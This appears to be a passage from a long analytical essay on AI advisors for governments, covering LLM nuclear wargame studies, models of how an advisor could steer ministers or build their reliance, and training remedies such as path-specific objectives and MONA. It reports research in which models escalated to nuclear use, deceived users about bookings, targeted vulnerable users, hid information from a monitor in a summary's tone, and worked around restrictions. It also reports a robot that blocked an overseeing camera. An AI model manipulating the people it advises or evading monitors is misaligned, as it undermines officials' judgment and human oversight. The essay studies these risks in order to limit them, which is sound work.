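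The model needs past values and a target for each indicator, such as infant mortality or school attendance. It also needs an estimate of how progress on one indicator tends to affect the others, since a new rural road may do more for attendance than a new classroom. Data on the quality of public institutions show how likely officials are to be caught wasting money. Spending records improve the results, but the model can run without them.

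The simulation then works as follows:

1. A simulated government divides its budget among the indicators, giving more to those far from their targets.
2. An official in charge of each indicator decides how much of the money to spend properly and how much to divert.
3. Each indicator has a chance of improving, which rises with the money spent properly and with progress on related indicators.
4. The government observes the results and any waste it has detected, and adjusts the budget. The officials also learn what they can get away with.
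5. The steps repeat until the indicators reach their targets or time runs out.

Guerrero and Castañeda adjust the model until its simulated indicators change about as much as the real ones did, then infer the government's past priorities. They can also test different budgets to estimate how long each target would take to reach. The simulated government pursues the targets throughout, but the calculation runs forward from the present, so the method is backcasting only in the loose sense that some planners use.

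In *How does government expenditure impact sustainable development?* (2022), Guerrero and Castañeda applied the method to 140 countries and found that some indicators would miss their targets even if governments spent far more on them, because the existing programmes were the problem. This finding is particularly useful for setting end states. A finance ministry that learns of such a bottleneck in advance can redesign the programme instead of enlarging it. An advisor that had to produce a plan for every target would be more likely to hide the problem in an optimistic assumption.

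The 2020 paper applies the method to Mexico's federal government, and the United Nations Development Programme has worked with the researchers to bring it to governments in Latin America. But nobody seems to have published a case in which a government moved money because of the model and then checked whether the indicators improved as predicted. Reproducing past changes is a weak test, because the researchers adjusted the model to do that. The network of effects between indicators is also uncertain, because seventy indicators have 4,830 possible one-way links, and researchers may have only fifteen or twenty annual values per indicator to estimate those links.

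A fairer test would fit the model to data up to, say, 2018 and compare its forecasts with what happened in the following years. An even better test would be for a country to let some of its states use the model's budget advice and compare their results with those of the other states. The method shows that a computer can plan toward seventy targets while allowing for officials who don't cooperate, but until someone runs such a test, it is unclear whether the advice is any good.

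### Language models as heads of state

Climate and budget models include no opponent who plans in response. In crisis simulations, language models play national leaders and react to each other. Two studies from 2024, both on models now long obsolete, started the debate. Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run eight invented countries, and found that the models escalated suddenly and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

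In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer and more elaborate game between two nuclear-armed states, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. On every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and chooses an actual one, which can be different. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Small random accidents sometimes escalate a nuclear-level action beyond what the model chose.

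Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2.

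The game's rules explain a good part of these figures, which made headlines. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore usually lost territory and gained nothing, because the game had no settlement that both sides could accept. The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. One warned that backing down would set off "a cascade of defections" among allies. A sensible human player trying to win might not have conceded either.

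The rules can't explain all of it, because the same rules produced very different games. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. That was the only game without a nuclear strike. In another scenario, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 destroyed each other in seven turns.

Payne's most relevant result for backcasting concerns deadlines. Nine games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn maximum, while twelve ended at a date given to the models in advance. The table leaves out games that a model played against itself.

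| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, often near the end. In one scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. That gave the side that was behind the same reason to gamble as the target of unemployment below 4% does.

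An advisor with a goal set for a fixed date might therefore recommend bigger risks as the date approaches, even after years of cautious advice. Payne's games offer only suggestive evidence for this, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening texts. One included a warning that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same text with and without a deadline would be an easy way to test whether the deadline itself leads to riskier advice.

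Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, though GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline shows that training on this literature doesn't make every model aggressive in every setting.

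A comparison with people gives a milder picture. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had the same briefings and options in four simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students also escalated, though moderately. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability.

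The low agreement is hard to interpret, because Solopova and colleagues don't compare one group of students with another, and two groups might have disagreed just as often. The finding about cooperative language is more useful, because an official who reads only an advisor's reasons could miss that its recommendations are becoming more severe.

### Single decisions and simple fixes

Benjamin Jensen, who had proposed language models for the US National Security Council, later helped test how they answer questions about nuclear policy. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, then put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each question offered a fixed set of options,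 much as a military staff presents courses of action to a commander.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Less than 2% of any model's answers recommended actual use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation 58% of the time. GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's, so the game itself probably explains much of its behavior in Payne's deadline games. The two measures differ, though, because a benchmark question ends after one answer and "no escalation" doesn't require giving anything up.

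How much the answers vary may matter more to governments than the average rates. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. Asking several times takes little effort, and if the answers differed, the minister would at least see that the model does not reliably recommend one option.

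Advice also depended on the country. On average, the models recommended nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different doctrines. For example, a quarter of the answers they read closely for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

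There is no human baseline, so we can't tell whether 8% or 23% is high. The fixed options also left out choices a diplomat would want. When the researchers let the models reject all the options in a small sample, they did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. This is also a reason to be careful about the lack of concessions in Payne's study, where a model that would have offered a deal could only choose from the list.

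The models' tendency to escalate, if it is a problem, may be partly easy to fix. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Eight simulated countries chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 days, each scored from −2 for peace talks and similar steps to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and adding short instructions.

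| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the instruction on de-escalation, the countries took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model, run ten times for each change in a scenario that began without a conflict. The scores still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is good.

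The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. An advisor could reduce its escalation score by doing very little, as GPT-5.2 did in the games it lost. Losing a border district may well be better than a nuclear war, but a government would want to know which it was choosing. The experiment does show that fewer than fifty words can change a model's strategic advice a great deal. That is reassuring as long as the words stay in the instructions, but limits can disappear from an agent's record when software summarises it.

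### When both sides have an AI strategist

In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr, a strategy researcher at RAND, considers an extreme version of these simulations, in which AI models guide most countries' strategy and mostly play against each other. Each model estimates what other countries intend, although other models may have shaped those intentions. The models exchange dozens of moves a day, probing for an advantage. Leaders could in principle step in, but they might be afraid to because the other side would keep moving at machine speed while they deliberated.

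Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in several scenarios, then discuss the lessons. The exercises suggested that even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He calls the evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because it comes from a small number of scenarios and a few models. He also thinks leaders may never hand their decisions over to AI completely.

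The argument depends on how fast countries can move. If each advisor proposed 24 moves a day and a cabinet met weekly, the cabinet would have 168 proposals to consider at each meeting, too many to examine properly. But an advisor that only writes text can't carry out any of them. Ships take days to arrive and sanctions need legal work, so people could insist on a slower pace in much of foreign policy. This would be harder in cyber operations or financial markets, where a move takes effect within seconds and waiting can be harmful.

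Standing goals would make the spiral more likely. If two advisors each replan whenever the situation changes, each one's move would prompt the other to replan, and neither would have a natural point to stop. The problem would be much worse with goals that conflict directly, such as control of the same strait, than with goals both countries can reach, such as cheap clean heat.

Payne's games offer some evidence on how well such advisors would understand each other. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models generally predicted each other well in games without deadlines, but their predictions could fail badly as a deadline approached. In two games, just before GPT-5.2's final attack, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats. A government could try to predict a rival by running the same commercial model. But Jensen's models changed their answers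 so often that this would give at best rough probabilities, and the government wouldn't know what instructions the rival had given its model.

### What comes from planning backward

The climate pathways offer the clearest lesson about backward planning. Modellers set a demanding target, and their programs met it with the cheapest option the assumptions allowed, which was a technology that barely existed. A language model planning toward 2045 could similarly rely on unproven levels of public support or speeds of construction. Officials can check for this by asking for a second plan that omits the least proven step. If no such plan exists, the target depends on that step, and the government should know this before it commits.

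The deadline effect in Payne's games probably also comes from planning toward an end, because a winner-takes-all date gives any player who is behind, human or machine, a reason to gamble. The lack of concessions mostly results from the scoring. The disagreement between runs and the differences between countries come from the particular models and may change in newer versions, so a government that buys an advisor would have to measure both again with each update.

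The climate models had no goal for how governments used the pathways. Nobody had adjusted them to produce results that ministers would adopt, and any influence they had came through the people who published and believed the results. Language models, by contrast, are trained partly on how people respond to their answers.

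## Why an advisor may steer the people it advises, and how training can limit this

An AI advisor that only writes text can bring about the future it is aiming for only through what officials do. The energy ministry's advisor therefore gets closer to its goal whenever an answer moves the minister toward decisions that would get homes off gas by 2045. This is true even if the target is good and the developers made no mistakes.

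### When an advisor gains from changing a decision

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a diagram of causes and effects to test whether a system can gain by controlling something. It can if a chain of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to the system's score. For the ministry's advisor, one chain runs from the advice to the minister's beliefs, then to the decision and the number of gas boilers in 2045.

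Ordinary persuasion also aims to change minds, as when a civil servant points out to a minister that boilers last fifteen years. An advisor steers when it picks arguments for their effect on the decision rather than their usefulness to the minister. Suppose new figures show that heat pumps cost 30% more than expected in old stone houses, which weakens the case for banning boilers. An advisor that informs puts this on the first page because the minister needs it to decide, while one that steers might put it in an annex to make the minister more likely to approve the ban. Every sentence in both reports could be true, so fact-checking wouldn't reveal the difference. A ministry could look for it by giving a copy of the advisor the opposite goal and comparing which facts each copy puts first.

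An advisor with a short planning horizon has less incentive to steer a minister, because training doesn't reward it for the minister's later decisions. Its answers may still change the minister's mind, but training hasn't selected them for that effect. However, if the advisor is scored on the minister's approval, it still has an incentive to flatter, because flattery raises its score immediately.

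A standing goal can also lead an advisor to steer the people it advises, whatever its training rewarded. In the wage-subsidy plan, for example, the minister's agreement was one more condition to meet. Models already sometimes treat a limit as an obstacle to a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions during assigned tasks, with minimal real-world impact. In simulated deployments, Anthropic has also found models pursuing their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. We can't tell from either finding how often an advisor would steer a minister.

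### Reliance as an investment

People can ignore any single answer from an AI advisor, but how often they do can change over months. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't find the way without the assistant. Oberman's model describes when an advisor would gain from encouraging this kind of dependence.

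Let e be the person's reliance, from 0 to 1. In each round of advice, the person does what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − e, and follows the advice with probability e. Reliance then changes:

new e = (1 − d)e + n(1 − e)

Here n is how much the advisor's message builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − e makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches its maximum. If n is 0.01 and d is 0, reliance takes 69 messages to grow from zero to 50%. If d is also 0.01, reliance levels off at 50%.

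In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that is more engaging or flattering and builds reliance. Its score is the user's approval. The second kind of answer immediately lowers the score by c. But a user who relies on the advisor second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher, so reliance adds a × e to the score in every round.

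Whether the investment pays depends on the advisor's patience, g. A reward in the next round counts g times as much as one now, a reward two rounds away counts g² times as much, and so on. Building reliance pays if

g > c / (an + c(1 − d))

With a = 1, c = 0.1, n = 0.01 and d = 0, the threshold is about 0.909. The first flattering message lowers the score by 0.1 in the round it is sent and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Those later gains are worth 0.09 in total at a patience of 0.9 and 0.19 at a patience of 0.95, so the message is worth sending only in the second case.

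The advisor eventually stops building reliance, because each message adds less than the one before. Under Oberman's formulas, an advisor with a patience of 0.95 builds reliance for 64 rounds, raising it to about 47%. After that, its best policy is to give the most helpful answer every time. An auditor who arrived in round 65 would find nothing wrong with the messages, even though reliance would be at its highest.

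Whether building reliance is worthwhile also depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. In a 15-round session, the first flattering message gains 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, just less than it loses at first. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, which is more than it loses. The best policy therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

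This switch is small at 16 rounds, where the best policy sends only one such message and reliance reaches 1%. Oberman chose the numbers for illustration, so they don't justify limiting ministers to 15 questions. Still, the same scoring rule can produce a harmless advisor in short sessions and a manipulative one in a long relationship, so a vendor that tests only short conversations could miss the problem.

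Oberman's advisor seeks approval, but a similar calculation would apply to an advisor with a standing goal. It would benefit from officials' reliance because it would make more progress toward the end state when they followed its advice more often. With a target nineteen years away, early effort to win the minister's trust would have many years to produce that progress.

### What a cap and a reset can do

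Oberman shows that checking before deployment that officials don't rely much on the advisor is a weak safeguard. No message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so each message looks acceptable when the advisor sends it, while reliance keeps rising. A message can even build reliance by recommending what the official already planned to do, so checking how far each message changes decisions won't catch the increase.

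A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations. This limits how much officials could lose from then on if the advisor worked against them. As a share of everything at stake, the loss is at most the cap divided by 1 − g, where g is patience. At a patience of 0.95, a 1% cap limits the loss to 20%, but a 5% cap guarantees nothing because the limit is 100%. These are worst-case limits, and in Oberman's simplest example the share lost equals reliance. A cap doesn't remove the advisor's incentive to build reliance up to the permitted level.

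A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, the advisor gives up more by building reliance than it can gain back before the reset, so the incentive to build it disappears. But a reset doesn't limit how high reliance can go during a session. If each message could close a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, 14 messages would take reliance from zero to 77%. Reliance also starts high if officials already trust the advisor when a session begins.

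Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting the advisor's notes doesn't change the minister's habits. A minister who came to trust the advisor on Monday will probably still trust it on Tuesday. The advisor can then benefit in later sessions from trust it built earlier, so its incentive to steer the minister returns if training counts those sessions. A real reset would have to change what the minister does, perhaps through regular periods of work without the advisor.

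Neither safeguard undoes past steering. Suppose a cap keeps reliance at 5%, and every week the advisor recommends an irreversible contract that the ministry would not otherwise sign. If each week is independent, the ministry has a 93% chance of signing within a year. Lowering the cap or resetting reliance afterwards would not cancel the contract. A real ministry would probably become suspicious after rejecting the same recommendation twenty times, so 93% is too high, but the advisor could recommend a different contract each week.

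Oberman's model leaves out an important way of using advice, which is to learn from it without following it. A driver who hears an unexpected direction might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. An official might reject a recommendation but learn from it how long boilers last. The model includes only obeying the advice or acting as if it hadn't arrived, so it can overstate what a critical reader loses.

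The model also leaves out effects that would make the problem worse. It holds the person's wants fixed, so the advisor can't change what the minister thinks is worth achieving. It also omits loss of skill. If officials haven't written a heating plan themselves for five years, bringing reliance back to zero won't restore their ability to write one. The model also uses a single number, e, for all subjects, though a minister might accept every boiler statistic and ignore all advice on foreign policy. Experiments with people are needed to find out how much officials rely on AI in practice.

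Even an advisor that never exploits its position reduces human agency in strategy. Oberman considers an advisor that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing in practice, but someone who relied heavily on the advisor could not resist if it changed.

### What models learn from approval

Oberman's model assumes that training finds the most rewarding policy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training finds in practice. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model its developers had already trained for safety, and rewarded it for positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. They repeated this over several rounds in four kinds of conversation.

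| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

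Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from some cases of advice on risky acts. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. One minister is more than 2% of a cabinet of thirty. An advisor with a file on each minister would have the kind of information it needs to treat them differently. If it steered only one of them, the other twenty-nine would report that it works well.

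Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. An advisor that does this to a minister is steering, and an official would find it much harder to detect than a false statement.

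This harmful behaviour appeared with planning horizons of only one or two steps, so a short horizon is not enough to prevent it. An advisor can earn approval within a single message by telling people what they want to hear, although building reliance takes longer. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase, but training also became unstable, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe.

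The experiments used only simulated users, some of them unrealistic. In the conversations about risky acts, for example, users who took the risk always had a good experience. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit simulated users' quirks, such as agreeing with its mistakes. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for simulated audiences, suggests repeating such experiments with real people, who can look things up and penalise invented facts. Ministers can ask their staff to do this for them.

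Evidence from real conversations is milder. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might weaken people's control over their own judgments and actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. The warning signs included Claude passing moral judgment on other people and writing complete personal messages, which users seemed to send word for word. Conversations with potential for such harm became more common over time.

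Users rated these conversations more highly, which is the result most relevant to training. A company that trained its model on those ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. The result doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour, and officials at work may rate advice differently from people asking about a relationship, but it does make the approval bonus in Oberman's model more plausible.

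Williams and colleagues note that when outside reviewers are paid to rate a model's answers, the model usually has no information about the individual reviewer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. A vendor of AI advisors to governments could therefore avoid training on ministers' ratings, which would remove the easiest way for the model to learn how to please a particular minister. The model could still learn what sways reviewers in general.

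### Removing the reward for swaying the minister

Developers could also change what counts toward the system's score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed this for things that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a vendor to specify which beliefs a minister ought to hold, but developers could exclude from the score anything the system gains by changing those beliefs.

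In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long way, the ice cream melts and the robot earns 1 point. The short way, along a river, earns 10 points, but a person is blocking the path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, because that earns more points.

Under a path-specific objective, the designers protect one variable, here the person's position. They score each action as if that variable had followed its normal course, whatever the robot did to it. The person would normally have stayed on the path, so barging and then taking the short way now scores 0. The long way still scores 1, so the robot takes it. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. So the robot can respond to a change in the protected variable, but it gains nothing from causing one.

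Suppose the heating minister has a 40% chance of supporting a boiler ban after a neutral briefing and a 70% chance after an alarming one. Ordinary training toward the 2045 target rewards the advisor for the extra 30 percentage points it gets from the alarming briefing. A path-specific objective uses 40% for both briefings, so the alarming one brings no extra reward. The advisor could still increase its reward by preparing a good plan for each decision the minister might make.

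In the river example, the robot has another route to the ice cream, but an advisor that only writes text can only achieve its goal through its readers. If designers protect everything the minister believes, no answer affects the score and the advisor has no reason to write a useful one. They would have to protect some things, such as the minister's priorities and trust in the advisor, while still rewarding the advisor for improving the minister's knowledge of costs and technology. That boundary is hard to draw, because a minister who learns that heat pumps are cheap may also start to care more about replacing boilers.

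Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, which chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and the systems scored points for clicks, so an ordinary system gained from making users' tastes more predictable. Using the method to protect users' preferences slowed the change in their tastes with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted, though, and did so to some extent even when recommendations were random. The method removes the incentive to change people, but a system can still change them by accident.

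It therefore works best when the protected variable is stable, meaning it doesn't easily change for the worse by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides, which is less reassuring if a whole government uses the same advisor.

The method has other drawbacks. The robot earns 1 point instead of 10, and a government would give up some progress toward its target whenever steering would have worked. Designers also need a causal model of how advice affects officials, and an assumption about how officials' views would have developed without the advice. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the required score, because it combines the results of the real advice with the views the minister would have held without it. Designers would have to rely on simulations, and a poor simulation of the minister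 would produce a poor estimate.

### A budget for changing minds

It might be necessary to limit how much an advisor influences people by accident. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) distinguishes a system that adapts to a user's preferences from one that gradually shifts them to suit its own objectives. The user may end up satisfied in both cases, so asking ministers whether they like the advice won't show which kind of system they have.

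Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing the person's preferences with those they would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Let D(t) be the gap between the two at time t. The proposed rule has two parts:

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

D(t) ≤ m for every t

B is the total budget for influence, and m is the largest permitted gap. Suppose a minister's support for a boiler ban would be 55 out of 100 with ordinary briefings but is 70 with the advisor, a gap of 15. If the gap lasts ten weeks, it uses 150 points of the budget, so the rule penalises lasting changes more than brief ones.

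Kanwal and Tran intend the second part to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. The advisor could reach the maximum permitted gap in a single week. Limiting speed would need a separate rule on how much D can grow each week.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If the minister normally hears from gas companies, ordinary briefings already include their influence, and an advisor that corrects a false claim by one of them may use up much of the budget. Under another of Kanwal and Tran's rules, the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences, and may reduce them where the evidence is reliable. The two rules can conflict when correcting a big mistake changes someone's mind. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance open, and acknowledge that these are partly moral choices.

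Without a budget for the advisor's influence, officials would be unprotected, but a very strict rule would make the advisor useless. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Carroll and colleagues on systems that can change people's preferences. One strict standard in that work accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, so the standard would often recommend it, even though a government that buys an advisor wants it to have some influence.

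At least part of an advisor's influence on people's beliefs can be measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, including beliefs about public policy, and compares people who talked to a model with people who read a static card. A ministry could run a similar comparison on its staff, with the card as the baseline. It would have to repeat the measurements over months, because shifts too small to notice in one conversation could add up.

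### Approving one step at a time

The remaining remedy shortens the planning horizon in training and gets foresight from people instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training picks the action that maximises

reward now + g × next reward + g² × the reward after that + …

MONA picks the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

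The overseer is a person, or a system standing in for one, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. An advisor could still learn to recommend training heat-pump installers years before they are needed, because an overseer can see why that helps. But training would not reward it for flattering a minister today to get a bill approved next year, unless the overseer approved of the flattery.

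Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model scored lower in training, but its programs worked much better.

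In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as a model could without using nationality. An advisor could hide a preference in the tone of a briefing in the same way.

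The third was a simple grid in which a robot had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so a robot with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. A MONA robot pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's judgment less accurate, the robot needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

MONA's main drawback is that the system can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A government might miss an equally surprising way to heat homes. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most bad behaviour.

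The approval has to come from judging the plan in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the results of letting another model finish the loan decision, hidden use of nationality returned. People tend to want to judge advisors by their results, but a government with a target in 2045 gives up less by judging plans in advance, because most of the results would arrive too late to train the advisor anyway.

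MONA fails if the advisor can sway the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the advisor's incentive to influence later steps and rewards, but not its incentive to influence the approval of the current step, so a single report that makes a bad plan look good can still earn a high score. MONA also can't prevent flattery that earns an immediate reward, which is much of what the models learned in Williams's experiments.

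An overseer who has already been swayed makes this worse, as Oberman's numbers show. Under MONA, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 and its later benefits don't count, so training discourages sending it. But suppose the overseer has read the advisor's reports for two years, now believes that ministers should follow the advisor more often, and gives an extra 0.15 for messages that encourage this. Training then rewards the advisor immediately for building reliance, which reinforces the overseer's mistake even if the advisor never planned to cause it.

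The overseers should therefore be people who haven't been receiving the advice, and preferably people who disagree about the target. They could also judge some plans without seeing the advisor's explanation, since Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a system explain its actions can make single-step manipulation more likely. The vendor's staff may be independent of the ministry, but if they do the judging, their own view of a good future affects the advice. The rules on government use should settle which institutions appoint and check the overseers.

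Even if the overseer in training were perfect, the advisor's instructions would still contain the standing goal. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes a reward for multi-step manipulation but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt it for other reasons. A ministry that tells a MONA-trained model to reach the 2045 target gives it a long-term goal again, and nobody seems to have tested whether the habits learned in training would last through years of pursuing it.

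## How officials respond to AI advice

Better training can weaken an AI advisor's incentive to steer ministers, but an advisor that only writes text can do harm only if ministers accept its advice. Few experiments have tested how readily officials accept AI advice. The main ones asked Dutch civil servants, Dutch police officers and American officer cadets to make narrow judgments, such as identifying an aircraft. None used a language model or asked for a strategy. Most experiments with language models recruited members of the public.

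### Experiments on officials

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can happen even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

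Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People with automation bias should follow the algorithm more often than the expert. The researchers found no sign of this in two samples of citizens (605 and 904 people) or among 1,345 civil servants.

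The result is reassuring about how algorithms compare with human experts, but participants may have trusted both too much. An AI advisor with no more authority than a senior human expert could still greatly influence a minister.

In the second experiment, citizens given either kind of advice were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal had just broken over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. If so, a well-known failure can make officials more careful, though the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

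Police officers were also selective about which advice they followed. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and adding explanations had no effect on their trust. This selectiveness means an officer with good judgment can correct a faulty system, but it also makes it hard for a sound system to correct an officer who is wrong. If ministers behave the same way, they will pay least attention to an AI advisor when their own judgment is wrong.

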